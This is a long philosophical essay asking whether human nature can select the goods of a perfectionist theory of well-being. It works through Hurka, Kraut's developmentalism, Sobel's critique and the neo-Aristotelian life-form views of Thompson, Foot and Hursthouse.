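For a species to have an essence as gold does, its members would all have to share some internal characteristic that nothing else has and that explains why they are as they are. Most philosophers of biology since the 1980s have denied that any species has one. *Recent Work on Human Nature* (Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer, 2014) sets out the reasons. A piece of gold doesn't have to come from other gold, but the members of a species have to be related by descent. They also vary in every respect.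 Some human beings can't walk upright, others can't speak, and no gene belongs to all and only the members of a species. Common ancestry explains why the members resemble one another, so there is no need to suppose a hidden essence as well.

Biologists disagree about what a species is, and a 1997 survey found at least twenty-eight definitions. *Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?*, which defends the consensus, argues that the main definitions share the idea that a species is a lineage evolving separately from others. On this view, a person is human because of her place in a family tree, so an exact copy of her that formed by chance on Nozick's distant planet wouldn't be human.

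If this is right, Hurka's rule has a problem. Descent from human ancestors may be a property that no human being could lack, but nobody can develop or exercise it. If it is the only essential property that humans have as humans, the rule selects no capacities and the theory yields no goods.

Michael Devitt, the most prominent dissenter, argues in *Biological Essentialism* (2023) that ancestry is at most part of what makes an organism a member of its species, and that the rest is internal and probably genetic. Biologists explain why an animal has a hump by saying that it is an Arabian camel, and he thinks such explanations can work only if being an Arabian camel involves something inside the animal.

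Devitt also accuses his opponents of confusing the question of what makes a group of organisms a species, as opposed to a subspecies or a family, with the question of what makes an organism a member of a particular species, such as the domestic dog. He holds that the biologists' definitions answer only the question about groups, so they can't rule out an internal essence for dogs or humans. The defence of the consensus agrees that the questions are distinct and that biologists mainly address the one about groups. But it argues that the questions are logically connected, and that the charge of confusion fails once we trace the connection.

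Like Devitt, Boulter defends hidden internal essences, and Dumsday argues that organisms have internal essences as organisms, whatever is true of species. But even if Devitt is right, that would help Hurka little. The essence Devitt defends is probably genetic, and Hurka would still have to show that the relevant genes are the ones that make people rational. A genetic feature found in every human being, including children who will never reason, can't be the capacity to reason.

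In *Darwinian Metaphysics*, Okasha suggests three possible explanations of why Kripke believed in biological essences while philosophers of biology rejected them. Kripke may not have known the biology, the philosophers of biology may not have known the metaphysics, or the two sides may have meant different things by "essence". The third explanation is Hurka's best hope, since he was never trying to classify organisms. He uses his explanatory method to find what best accounts for human behaviour, which is largely a question for psychology.

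Kronfeldner and colleagues describe several concepts of human nature that would suit this purpose. On one, human nature consists of the features that explain much of the rest of human life, whether or not every human has them. Their example comes from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compared humans with other primates and concluded that humans have a special ability to form joint goals and intentions. This ability may explain human language and how culture accumulates, although a person who lacked it would still be human.

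A perfectionist could give rationality the same explanatory role, which would greatly weaken the objections about species and newborns. But the theory could then no longer exclude Williams's examples just because people could lack those traits and still be human. Having sex in every season might explain a good deal about human couples and families, and aggression might explain a good deal about human history. If so, a rule based on explanatory importance would have to include them.

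### Hurka's change of mind

Most of *Perfectionism* survives these objections, because most of it doesn't depend on human nature. Hurka devoted three chapters to human nature and eight to a theory of knowledge, achievement and how to measure them, which he thought he could also defend separately.

He moved away from the original project in stages. By 2001, von Kriegstein reports, he had become a pluralist who counted knowledge and achievement as perfectionist goods and pleasure as a separate good with no basis in the development of human capacities. This let him accept that pleasure is good for people without having to ground it in the human essence, but it also meant that the Perfection Principle no longer explained every good on his list.

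By 2014 Hurka still found it appealing to ground the good in human nature, but he was "less confident" that the best explanations of human behaviour pick out all and only the properties worth developing. He now preferred to value knowledge and achievement on their own. He added that virtue, which he also counts as a good, doesn't fit a framework based on human nature at all.

His doubts extended to every attempt to justify moral judgments by deriving them from some deeper subject. He recommends looking for general principles close to the judgments themselves. His account of knowledge and achievement still provides such principles, because it explains the greater worth of a theory of rain over a count of grass by differences in extent and organization. It no longer offers a reason why extent and organization matter. The mathematician would get a better answer than "because it isn't on the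 list", but only if she already cared about extent and organization.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the goods in *The Best Things in Life*, Hurka's book for general readers, are pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship. Health, which his 1993 theory derived from the human body, is not among them.

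## Can healthy development select the right goods?

Newborns are a problem for Hurka's rule because they can't reason yet. A perfectionist can avoid the problem by asking what newborns are growing into. Richard Kraut, a scholar of Plato and Aristotle, built a theory of well-being on this idea in *What Is Good and Why* (2007). He calls the theory developmentalism.

Kraut holds that flourishing is good for a living thing, and that living things flourish by growing, maturing and using their powers. Sobel (2010), in *The Limits of the Explanatory Power of Developmentalism*, quotes his definition of these as the powers that living things "naturally have at an early stage of their existence" when conditions are favourable. Kraut finds five kinds of power in human beings: cognitive, affective (emotional), sensory, social and physical. A person flourishes if she has developed these powers and enjoys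 using them.

On this view, reasoning can be part of a baby's good even though she can't reason yet. The theory also allows more goods than Hurka's does for a child with severe brain damage who will never reason. If she can hear, feel affection and enjoy company, it is good for her to be held and to listen to music she likes.

### Starting from childhood

Kraut's main opponents are desire theorists, and he uses small children to argue against them. According to a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that these theorists face a dilemma. If they count an infant's simple desires, they get the wrong results, since toddlers want to swallow marbles and throw themselves off high places. If they count only plans and long-term goals, their theory doesn't apply to infants, who have none. Parents shape a toddler's desires for her own good rather than consulting them to find out what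 is good for her, and in doing so they rely on a rough idea of how a child should grow up.

Kraut uses this shared idea to identify the natural powers. LeBar (2008), in *Development and Reasons*, thinks this is a good place to start because people agree much more about what is good for children than about what is good for competent adults.

Kraut also wants "good for" to mean the same thing for all living things. A plant has no point of view, so "good for" a plant can't mean good from its point of view. He proposes that something is good for a living thing when it suits that thing and serves it well. In this sense, light is good for a ficus, exercise for a poodle and friendship for a daughter.

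Kraut adds, as a plausible working hypothesis, that something can be good for a person only if she enjoys it. On this view, a girl who hates every minute of her violin practice gets no benefit from the practising itself, though it may benefit her later. He also gives the cognitive, affective, social and physical powers roughly equal weight, whereas Hurka ranked the body below reason.

The equal weighting gives Kraut a new answer to the example of the mathematician who counts blades of grass. Hurka had to criticize the structure of her beliefs, whereas Kraut can point to the powers she isn't using. If counting takes up all her time, she is neglecting her friends, her emotions and most of her senses, and a brilliant theory of grass growth wouldn't make up for that. This answer fails if she counts only during office hours and has a full life in the evenings. Kraut would then have to explain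 why counting is a poor use of her cognitive powers in particular, and his general theory offers little explanation of that.

### Why Kraut thinks he avoids the selection problem

Most perfectionists describe human nature first and then work out which goods follow from it. Kraut instead starts with things that people already believe to be good for children, adults, animals and plants, and looks for what they have in common. He denies that developmentalism begins by assuming that whatever nature gives people must be good for them. In a 2009 review of Kraut's book, Turton reports that Kraut says he found that each of these goods consisted in the enjoyable development or exercise of natural powers. Kahane (2007), in *Meditations on the flourishing and the fallen*, adds that for Kraut the appeal to nature results from trying to unify these beliefs, and that Kraut thinks this protects him from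 objections based on evolutionary theory.

Williams's examples therefore aren't direct counterexamples to Kraut's view. People do have a natural capacity to kill for fun, but Kraut argued only that good things turn out to be exercises of natural powers, which doesn't imply that every exercise of a natural power is good.

However, a claim of this form can only exclude candidates. If all goods are exercises of natural powers, then something that exercises no natural power isn't a good, but it doesn't follow that the many things that do exercise one are goods. Kraut's fuller formula does seem to include candidates as well as exclude them. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as identifying flourishing with the maturation and exercise of "certain cognitive, social, affective, and physical skills". But the word "certain" doesn't specify which skills those are, so the selection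 problem remains.

Kraut also thinks the breadth of his theory supports it, because an account of the human good is stronger if it fits into a framework for the whole living world than if it needs one notion of "good for" for people and another for everything else. Such a framework is reasonable to want, but it is evidence for the theory only if facts about plants and animals help to determine what the theory implies about people.

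### Destructive powers, simulated love and pain

Children naturally develop many powers that nobody would include on a list of goods. Most learn to lie before they start school, and they get better at it as they learn what other people know. They also learn to hit, to break things and to leave other children out. These powers mature as children grow up, and some people enjoy using them.

Kraut considers someone who enjoys exercising his capacities destructively. He grants that this isn't good for the person in itself, if we count it as the activation of destructive powers. Fletcher (2009) explains in his review of the book that Kraut doesn't regard the case as a counterexample, because he offers developmentalism only as a generalization about what is good for people. Fletcher thinks this makes the theory weaker than Kraut's presentation suggests. He also notes that Kraut criticises desire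 theorists for treating the satisfaction of any desire as good whatever its content, and that a critic could make the same complaint about a theory that treats any enjoyable exercise of a skill as good. Kraut can avoid the complaint by allowing exceptions, but the theory doesn't tell us which exceptions to allow.

Kraut tries harder to derive an answer when he discusses love. Suppose a man's partner only pretends to love him, so well that he never suspects. Kraut compares this with imagining that you are exercising, which does nothing for your muscles. He concludes that it would be good for the man to perceive with pleasure that he is loved, but the man doesn't perceive this, because he isn't loved.

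Sobel thinks this is the right kind of argument because it starts from a physical power that people share with animals, but he rejects the comparison. Imaginary push-ups don't make you stronger. A man who has lived for years with a partner as convincing as Meryl Streep, however, may learn a great deal about loving someone and treat his next partner better as a result. His social powers have developed, so the problem with the relationship can't be that it failed to develop them. Kraut could answer that loving someone is something two people do together, so the man has trained the power without ever fully exercising it. But the comparison with exercise doesn't give Kraut the reason he needs for describing the power that way.

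Kraut's account of pain also starts from disease, which affects all species. He suggests that pain, nausea and chills are often disorders of the sensory system, so a person in pain is failing to flourish as a sensing being. Sobel replies that such sensations usually result from a disorder elsewhere in the body, and that a sick person who felt nothing might have a second thing wrong with him. Fletcher gives the example of being poked with a stick, which hurts because the senses are working properly.

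Fletcher's other objection is about the order of explanation. Kraut writes that in a person who feels bad, the sensory system is disordered "from the point of view of our well-being". This suggests that the senses count as disordered because pain is bad, whereas developmentalism must use the disorder to explain why pain is bad.

### Sobel's three models

Sobel asks how Kraut gets from five broad kinds of power to a definite view about which capacities matter. He argues that, without further detail, Kraut's terms exclude almost nothing. "Developing properly" may mean no more than improving, and a "power" may be anything a thing can do or be. Even a desire theorist could accept Kraut's account on this reading, since people can form preferences and try to satisfy them.

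Sobel describes three ways general theory and intuitions about particular cases might combine to make the account more specific. The destructive capacities that trouble Kraut are a good test of all three. Suppose a man likes burning down empty barns, and plans and sets his fires with great skill.

On the **top-down** model, we identify the relevant capacities without consulting our intuitions about what is good for people. We study what flourishing involves in plants and animals, and what is essential to human beings, and only then check whether the resulting list fits our intuitions. According to Sobel, Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse work this way. Hursthouse, for example, evaluates living things partly by how well they survive and reproduce.

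To apply this model to the arsonist, we would ask whether his powers resemble the ones that matter in other species. Some of them may. A wolf cub flourishes by growing into an animal that can bring down a deer, and adults in many mammal species kill members of their own kind. If the comparison counts the arsonist's skill as part of his flourishing, the theory conflicts with our intuitions, which is evidence against it. If the comparison excludes his skill, perhaps because burning barns helps nobody survive or reproduce, the theory has explained why the skill doesn't count, since nobody adjusted it to produce that result.

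Kraut says we can see no merit in the idea that developing our destructive capacities is good for us, but he doesn't try to derive this from facts about living things in general. Sobel finds the same pattern in Kraut's claim about enjoyment, which Kraut defends before introducing developmentalism.

On the **bottom-up** model, we begin with our intuitions and adjust the list of capacities to fit them. We are confident that arson does the arsonist no good, so we remove destructive powers from the list. The theory then gives the right verdict, but only because we adjusted it to do so. If the arsonist asks why his skill isn't good for him, we can reply that it isn't one of the relevant capacities. If he asks why not, we can only say that exercising it does him no good. Sobel thinks this model fits Kraut's treatment of many cases. But a theory built to match our intuitions can't explain or justify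 them, and Kraut says the main merit of developmentalism is that it explains why good things are good.

The remaining model is **reflective equilibrium**, in which we adjust general principles and judgments about cases to each other until they agree. Sobel does not object to this method and considers it Kraut's best option. Our conviction about the arsonist would count as evidence, but the general theory would have to contribute something too.

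A man who enjoys ruining farmers has probably failed to develop sympathy, which belongs to the affective and social powers, so developmentalism can explain why his life lacks something that would be good for him. But this doesn't show that the fires add nothing to his life, any more than a scientist's loneliness shows that her discoveries add nothing to hers. The explanation also may not fit every arsonist, since the members of a gang may be devoted to one another. And he uses some of the powers on Kraut's list, since planning a fire is a cognitive activity and climbing into a hayloft is a physical one. Kraut's concession applies only if we describe what the man does as using destructive powers. The general theory gives no reason to prefer that description to "careful planning", so we seem to choose it because we already judge the activity worthless.

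Sobel thinks general theory has too small a role throughout the book. Kraut gives no general method for identifying a species' relevant capacities, and no final list with an account of what unites its members. He could have argued for weighting the powers equally from the structure of the human soul, or from what matters to living things generally, but he says only that there is no reason to think they differ in importance. Sobel concludes that Kraut has a list of things that benefit people but "lacks a theory" of what they have in common. Kahane reached a similar verdict in 2007. He wanted clear criteria for what counts as a natural capacity and as developing it appropriately, and he thought Kraut's conclusions rested on examples and particular arguments when they were supposed to rest on the doctrine.

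Psychology might supply the missing criteria. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks that developmentalism directs us to developmental and clinical psychology, though Kraut is content to rely on common sense. Child psychiatrists diagnose conduct disorder in children who persistently bully, steal or set fires, so a developmentalist could exclude arson on medical grounds. But judgments about how people should live also influence what psychiatrists classify as a disorder. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as one until 1973.

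### Is a well-organized list enough?

Kraut has a good reply to Sobel. He never tried to derive the human good from a neutral description of human nature, and Von Kriegstein, who criticises theories with that ambition, notes that Kraut explicitly rejects it. Kraut tries to organise what people already believe, and this can be explanatory. Similarly, linguists writing the grammar of a language collect speakers' judgments about which sentences sound right, look for rules behind them, and revise the rules when they give the wrong results. The rules can still explain why a new sentence sounds wrong.

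In *Oysters and Experience Machines*, his Tanner Lectures at Stanford, Kraut (2017) sets much the same standard for theories of well-being, saying that such a theory has power if it explains what is good in a wide range of lives by appeal to a small number of features. He denies that it needs a complete list. Judging novels takes a rough standard and wide reading, he argues, and nobody complains that there is no closed list of good novels, because people keep writing them. This is a fair answer to Sobel's complaint that Kraut never gives a final list of capacities, but it doesn't answer the complaint that he gives no standard for adding to it.

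Developmentalism does reasonably well by Kraut's test. It covers a wide range of lives with five kinds of power, and sometimes overrules common opinion. Von Kriegstein counts Kraut among the perfectionists who accept the unwelcome conclusion that pleasure as such has no value, which someone who only copied intuitions wouldn't do. But he also counts him among those who have adjusted their theories to make room for some pleasures, and this mixture is roughly what we should expect from reflective equilibrium.

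The comparison with grammar also shows a shortcoming of developmentalism. A grammar is useful because it can tell us whether a sentence nobody has considered is grammatical, but developmentalism doesn't tell us whether a newly described power is relevant. Although it organizes the goods well, we still have to judge bad traits one at a time, and the selection problem is mostly about those traits.

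### Are these the right powers?

Other objections concern what the theory leaves out. Turton imagines giving his cat cybernetic wings and teaching him to use them safely. Cats can't fly naturally, so on Kraut's theory flying can't be part of the cat's flourishing, yet Turton is sure it would be good for him. He would catch more birds, which he enjoys, and escape the neighbour's dog. Kraut could reply that flying would be good for the cat as a means, because it would help him hunt and stay safe, which are natural for a cat. A cat that simply loves to fly is a harder case for Kraut. Humans may one day face the same question about new senses or better memories. Kraut's reference to favourable conditions can easily cover schooling, but it is less clear that it covers implants.

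Sobel's simplest counterexample is about ice cream. You like pistachio but are crazy about chocolate, and the two are equally healthy. Almost anyone would say the chocolate is better for you. But Kraut treats enjoyment as a condition that each flavour either meets or fails, and he resists tying the size of the benefit to how much you like the flavour. Both flavours meet the condition, so his theory gives you no reason to prefer the chocolate. The same goes for choosing between a job you like and a job you love. Kraut could let stronger enjoyment count for more, and Sobel sees nothing in the theory to prevent this. He takes that as further evidence of how little the theory constrains.

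LeBar objects that Kraut treats reason as one of several powers that all need developing. For Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics, practical wisdom also directs how the other powers develop. Human beings can develop in many directions, so nature alone doesn't settle what proper development is, and each person has to work much of it out by reasoning. This suggests another way to exclude the arsonist's skill, since a wise person wouldn't cultivate it. But this works only if we can say what wisdom is without first deciding which powers are worth cultivating.

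Boyle makes a similar but simpler complaint in *Making Good*, a review of Kraut's book in The New York Sun. He thinks an account of the human good should start with how people differ from wolves and orchids, above all in their ability to bind themselves to laws.

### Kraut's later view

In 2018 Kraut expanded his Tanner Lectures into a book, *The Quality of Life*, which changes his theory considerably. He now defends "experientialism", the view that well-being consists of many goods, all of them experiences, and that pleasure is only one element of a good experience. He says that if someone could give you the pleasure of hearing a great orchestra without the sound, you would be deeply disappointed.

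One of Kraut's arguments starts from Aristotle's remark that nobody would envy a virtuous man who slept through his whole life. Aristotle concluded that the good must be virtuous activity and not just virtue. Kraut thinks the sleeper mainly lacks conscious experience.

Natural powers still matter in the new theory, but for a different reason. Kraut says in the lectures that the best things in life become fully available only when people's powers have matured. He illustrates this with Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they choose while they float in a tank. A three-year-old might ask the machine for two years of eating chocolate cake, and then for two more. Kraut thinks that she would be missing a great deal because her experience is so narrow, and that a life of eating real cake would be just as poor.

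Kraut no longer uses human nature to explain which experiences are good. He relies instead on the judgment of people who have had them and on philosophical argument. For instance, he is sure that a good human life of normal length is better than the life of an oyster that feels faint pleasure for thousands of years, and he says this needs no explanation because our experience has made it self-evident.

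The change reverses Kraut's verdict on simulated love. Theunissen (2023), in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being*, points out that on the new theory it makes no difference to the quality of your life whether your friends care for you. Jeff McMahan, in his review of *The Quality of Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is willing to believe that food, chess and music would be as good, or almost as good, in the machine, but can't accept this about love. Kraut affirmed the importance of natural powers both when he thought love had to be real to benefit us and when he thought it didn't. This supports Sobel's suspicion that the appeal to natural powers never settled the question.

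Theunissen prefers the earlier theory. In one of Kraut's examples, a mathematician solves a problem in her sleep and remembers nothing when she wakes. Kraut thinks this does her no good, and infers that the value of solving problems lies in the experience of exploring them. Theunissen replies that the forgotten solution is a loss because the mathematician can't write it up, discuss it or build on it. These are conscious activities, but that doesn't mean she does them to be in a certain state of mind.

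Kraut's 2007 theory can also explain why advanced dementia is bad for an adult who may be as contented as a baby and have much the same experiences. Kraut now says that the two are equally well off. McMahan thinks that the adult's condition is bad for him and the baby's isn't bad for her, but he has only a strong intuition to support this. He considers whether the difference is that the baby is growing while the adult is declining, but doubts that the direction of a life can explain why a particular moment in it is good or bad. The 2007 theory doesn't need to appeal to direction. It implies that whatever prevents a living thing from using its mature powers is bad for it. Dementia does that to the adult at every moment, while the baby has no mature powers yet and is developing hers on time.

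## Can the human life form select the right goods?

When we say that a baby is developing on time, we rely on a standard of how human beings grow up. Hurka needed such a standard to exclude liability to disease, and Kraut needed one to exclude the arsonist's skills, but neither got it from a neutral description of human beings. The neo-Aristotelians Michael Thompson, Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse instead argue that describing a living thing already involves a standard for things of its kind, so "human nature" is a normative notion.

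### What a field guide describes

Sentences like "The wolf hunts in packs" appear in field guides and nature documentaries. Thompson calls the thought such a sentence expresses a natural-historical judgment. The subject of the judgment is a life form, roughly a species considered as a way of living.

In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson imagines a biologist who finds a jellyfish on a distant reef. Its tentacles are so short that she takes it for a deformed member of a species she knows. Then she finds that the reef is full of similar jellyfish, realizes they are healthy members of a new species, and begins a monograph on "the umbrella jelly". She writes that the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles and lays hundreds of eggs, which develop into polyps and then adults.

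These claims describe how the life of an umbrella jelly goes when nothing interrupts it, and they aren't statistics. The average umbrella jelly probably doesn't have 144 tentacles, because many have lost some. Hardly any of the eggs become adults, but it is still true that the egg develops into a polyp.

Thompson (1995), in *The Representation of Life*, adds a logical difference between natural-historical judgments and claims about most members of a group. Natural-historical judgments can be combined however many exceptions there are. If the bobcat has four legs and the bobcat breeds in spring, then the bobcat both has four legs and breeds in spring. But if most members of a club are women and most are over sixty, it doesn't follow that most are women over sixty.

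He also argues that nobody can describe living things without such judgments. Cell division is reproduction in an amoeba but growth or repair in a human body, though the two processes look much alike under a microscope. An observer can tell which is happening only with some idea of how that kind of creature lives.

### From description to defect

Thompson gets from description to evaluation by the rule that if the S is F, and this S is not F, then this S is defective in that respect. The cat has four legs, so a cat with three is defective in that respect. He contrasts this with a rule for oddity, by which something is odd if it lacks a feature that most things of its sort have. The features of the majority have little bearing on the odd one, whereas the life form is already part of how we understand the individual cat.

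This view helps account for people who can't reason. "Human beings reason" is true in the field-guide sense even though newborns can't reason yet and a few people never will. A child with severe brain damage is fully human, but she lacks something that belongs to human life. Hurka's rule made it hard to say either.

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot argues that a feature matters to whether a creature is defective only if it has a role in the creature's survival or reproduction. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head is unusual but not defective, because the patch seems to do nothing for it. A peacock needs his tail to attract a mate, so a poor tail is a defect. As Levy (2009) explains, these evaluations depend on a trait's general role in the life of the species. A slow deer is defective even on a day when the fast one runs into a trap. A defect also doesn't have to harm the creature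 that has it. A honeybee that doesn't dance is defective, and so is a wolf that takes a share of the meat without joining the hunt.

Foot evaluates human beings in the same way, but by their wills rather than their bodies. Hacker-Wright (2012), in *Ethical Naturalism and the Constitution of Agency*, quotes one of her examples. Our way of life requires that a stranger who finds us asleep not think it all right to kill us or take the tools we need tomorrow. Someone who does think so is defective as a human being, much as the free-riding wolf is defective as a wolf.

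Excellence is harder to derive from a life form than defect is. Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, imagine a snail whose shell is much stronger than other snails' shells and no heavier. The shell is excellent because it does what shells are for so well, even though it isn't characteristic of snails. Foot could accept this, but she would then need an account of what a creature's traits are for.

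### Hursthouse's four ends

Hursthouse gives one in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She holds that we evaluate social animals by how well their parts, bodily processes, actions and emotions serve four ends:

1. the survival of the individual;
2. the continuance of the species;
3. the pleasures characteristic of the species, and freedom from pain;
4. the good functioning of the social group.

Settegast argues in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends* that plants have only the first two of the four ends, animals with feelings also have the third, and animals that live in groups have all four. The ends also limit one another, so a trait has to help an animal achieve them together.

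Hursthouse also evaluates human beings on how they act on reasons. She thinks reason changes how people pursue the four ends, but doesn't give them a fifth, such as philosophical contemplation. Wolves have more or less one way of raising their young, while people have many and can ask whether each is good. So she says that the only characteristic human way of living is "a rational way", meaning any way that people can rightly see as good. She allows that very few people may live like this.

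The table applies her scheme to a good trait and a bad one. The entries are rough judgments, and the last row covers the rational way.

| Test | Cooperation | Aggression towards outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Individual survival | Helps | Dangerous, but may win food and land |
| Continuance of the species | Helps | Little effect in a numerous species |
| Characteristic pleasures | Helps | Some attackers enjoy it |
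| Functioning of the group | Helps | May unite the attackers' group |
| Can people rightly see it as good? | Yes | No |

Cooperation passes every test. People gather food, build houses and raise children together, so someone who can't cooperate is badly equipped for human life. But the four ends don't clearly exclude aggression towards outsiders, because the fourth end concerns an animal's own group, which may benefit greatly from a successful raid. A field guide could include the sentence "The male chimpanzee patrols the borders of his territory and attacks strangers." Aggression towards outsiders fails only in the last row, where we ask whether people have good reason to behave that way.

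John Hare raises a general version of this difficulty in *God's Command*. According to Moral Apologetics' summary, *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2*, he objects that the four ends don't explain why some dispositions to pursue them are good and others aren't.

Hursthouse thinks the ends rule out some traits. Her example is the impartial benevolence that Peter Singer recommends, which gives equal weight to the interests of all species. She tentatively doubts that it could be a virtue, because it seems likely to serve the human species and its social groups less well than ordinary benevolence does. Her later reply to a critic, *Virtue Ethics vs. Rule-Consequentialism* (Hursthouse 2009), weakens the test, requiring only that a virtue promote the four ends or at least not work against them.

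### Good as a human being, and good for one

Foot and Hursthouse explain what makes someone a good human being. Like Aristotle's function argument, their account leaves open whether being a good human being is good *for* that person. Peter Geach, a philosopher who influenced Foot, wrote that people need virtues as bees need stings, even though a bee may die by stinging. A bee that dies stinging an intruder has functioned well as a bee, but it would be strange to say that this was good for it.

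Hursthouse answers that virtue is the only reliable way to flourish, much as a sensible diet and exercise are the only reliable way to be healthy, though neither guarantees success. Hacker-Wright gives two reasons to doubt this. An honest person in a depraved society may suffer for her honesty, and human psychology may make morality more frustrating than fulfilling. Copp and Sobel add that Hursthouse has not ruled out that being selfish, detached and cautious benefits people just as reliably.

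In *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, Groll and Lott try to close the gap in a different way. They argue that sunshine is good for a cactus, a mountain stream for a salmon and milk for a baby because each enables the organism to carry out the activities characteristic of its kind. These things could hardly be good for the organism if the life they make possible weren't good for it too. Groll and Lott conclude that what is good for a living thing, in the fullest sense, is living well as the kind of thing it is.

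Groll and Lott test this on tigers. A zoo tiger that gets its meat from a keeper seems better off than one that has to hunt, although tigers characteristically hunt. They answer that the food is good for it only because it suits a tiger's digestion, and that not hunting is still a loss, which is why the better zoos keep their animals active. A tiger that could run at 150 miles an hour, faster than any ordinary tiger, would also benefit. They think this is because it could hunt better, and hunting is part of a tiger's life.

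This argument works well for traits that serve the animal that has them, but less well for traits that mainly serve others. The free-riding wolf eats, grows and breeds, and it can still run and play without risking injury in a hunt. Groll and Lott could say that it misses out on the hunt itself, but that may not be much of a loss. The argument therefore supports the claim that learning, seeing and friendship are good for people more strongly than the claim that justice is. A successful swindler may be a defective human being, but we need a further argument to show that his frauds are bad for him.

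### What did evolution select for?

Critics of the neo-Aristotelians often start from the fact that human beings evolved. Biologists have their own notion of what a trait is for. On a common account, the heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood. Millum (2006) argues that this notion, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls "proper function", explains more than Foot's and Thompson's does, and that we should defer to it where the two conflict. He concludes that natural goodness and moral goodness are different kinds of goodness.

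The two notions give different answers. Copp and Sobel point out that evolutionary biologists would probably reject all four of Hursthouse's ends, since by their standard an animal functions well if it does what tends to pass on its genes. That often means helping close relatives rather than the species. It can also favor killing, as when male lions take over a pride and kill the cubs, which often makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. By this standard, a lion that spares the cubs may be defective. A wolf that avoids the dangers of the hunt may also leave more offspring, at least while most of the pack still hunts. According to Moral Apologetics, Hare thinks there is no determinate answer about whether this wolf is defective, because whether a trait is adaptive depends on circumstances. Aggression towards outsiders might also meet the evolutionary standard, just as it might have passed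 the simple rule based on natural selection.

Foot replies that the critics are using "function" in a different sense from hers. Calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about the history of the species, whereas she is describing the part the trait plays in its members' lives now. Thompson similarly argues that even if God had created an animal because he wanted plenty of pink fur along the banks of the Monongahela River, this wouldn't tell us what the fur does in the animal's life.

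The reply is fair, and it means that Foot doesn't have to approve of whatever natural selection favoured. But the lions are still a problem for her, because "The male lion kills the cubs when he takes over a pride" could appear in a field guide and doesn't mention genes or history. Copp and Sobel also doubt that observing animals yields a single standard. A vet who cared only about her patient might regard a bird's alarm call as a bad habit because it attracts the predator's attention, while Hursthouse would count it as a virtue because it protects the flock. Copp and Sobel suspect that Foot and Hursthouse choose the standard for animals that best matches what they already think about people.

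Thompson answers that observation isn't our only way of learning about our own life form. Someone who gets up from the kitchen table to put a camera away upstairs knows what he is doing before there is anything to observe. From this knowledge he can infer that he belongs to a kind of creature that acts on intentions, which a Martian would have to discover by observing humans. Thompson suggests that people may know what counts as a good reason for a human being in a similar way, "from within". If so, evidence of how often people have attacked strangers, such as fractured skulls, could not show that attacking strangers belongs to the human life form.

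### Does reason do the selecting?

This answer protects the theory from evolutionary biology, but it changes what selects the traits. Suppose someone concludes that aggression towards harmless strangers is no part of the human life form. Her conclusion restates her judgment that people have no good reason to attack harmless strangers. She can't have based it on rarity, since such aggression isn't rare, or on the four ends, since they don't settle the question.

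Thompson more or less accepts this. At the end of *Apprehending Human Form* he says that we can judge which practical thoughts are characteristic of human beings only by applying our own fundamental practical judgments, which come from upbringing and reflection. In an appendix to *The Representation of Life* he writes that our confidence in considerations of justice must at some level be groundless. He even allows that justice might have no place in the lives of intelligent Martians. Callicles, the character in Plato who thinks justice is a mere convention that shackles the strong, might be right about them. Callicles could also accept the concepts of life form and defect and say that among human beings the just man is stunted. He and Foot would then disagree about which traits belong to human life, and those concepts wouldn't settle the disagreement.

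Copp and Sobel use Hursthouse's example of Singer's benevolence to present her with a dilemma. If the four ends imply that his benevolence is not a virtue, then nature determines how people should be, which she denies. If they don't imply this, they don't determine what a virtue is. Without the four ends, her view is that people should do what they can rightly see themselves as having reason to do, and Copp and Sobel say that "this is not a theory". They also ask why our species is the kind that matters, when each of us is also a mammal, a rational agent and a member of some local group. Settegast answers that a lion is a good mammal by being a good lion, and that the idea of a person has too little content to provide standards of its own.

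Settegast defends Hursthouse by arguing that she never meant to derive ethics from a neutral account of human nature. Hursthouse holds that people can test their ethical beliefs only against their other ethical beliefs, and she borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea one plank at a time. The sailors might eventually replace every plank, so the method doesn't simply confirm whatever beliefs we started with.

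This seems right as an account of how people revise their ethical views, but it gives up the requirement that a rule for selecting traits not rely on judgments about what is good. If the mathematician on Harvard's lawns asks why counting grass is a poor way to use her reason, Hursthouse can tell her that it isn't a way of living that people can rightly see as good, but that is the judgment she was asking about.

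Facts about human life still shape the reasons people have. If children could fend for themselves from birth, or if people never slept and couldn't be injured, people would have much less reason to value patience, trust and protection from violence. But people must use judgment to decide what their reasons are. Hacker-Wright responds to these difficulties by resting the case for justice on human agency instead of on claims about what makes people happy.

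### Is human nature a mixed bag?

Groll and Lott approach the question through the debate about using biotechnology to enhance people. Allen Buchanan and others argue that human nature is a mix of good and bad traits, so we can't infer whether to keep a trait from the fact that it is natural. Groll and Lott call this the Inert View.

Groll and Lott accept it for human nature in the statistical sense. Buchanan defines human nature as the traits that most mature human beings have, that education can't easily remove, and that help to explain widespread behaviour. But Groll and Lott point out that he needs to know what "mature" means, and he can't find that out by counting. Birds near Chernobyl have unusually small brains because radiation has stunted them. If the same radiation covered the whole earth, every bird would be stunted, but having a small brain still wouldn't be part of what it is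 for a bird to be mature. So even the statistical concept depends on the idea of a life form.

They argue that the human life form isn't a mix of good and bad traits. If 90% of adults had a heart defect that made them nap every afternoon at three, napping at three would be part of human nature by Buchanan's definition, but it wouldn't belong to the life form, because a defect interrupts the life that the form describes. They treat Buchanan's own example, a bias against outsiders, the same way. Calling it a bias implies that people misjudge outsiders, so it is a malfunction of human judgment however common it is.

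The heart is an easy case because everyone agrees about what hearts do. Bias against outsiders is harder, because someone who thinks it right to put one's own people first will call the same disposition loyalty and include it in the human life form. Groll and Lott don't claim to settle which description is right. They say that they offer no account of what the life form contains, and they compare the concept to well-being, which also gives no guidance until someone specifies what it consists of. Their argument does refute the claim that nothing follows from human nature in any sense, because on their view there is always some reason to preserve what belongs to the life form. But there is always such a reason partly because anything we recognise as a defect doesn't count as belonging to the life form.

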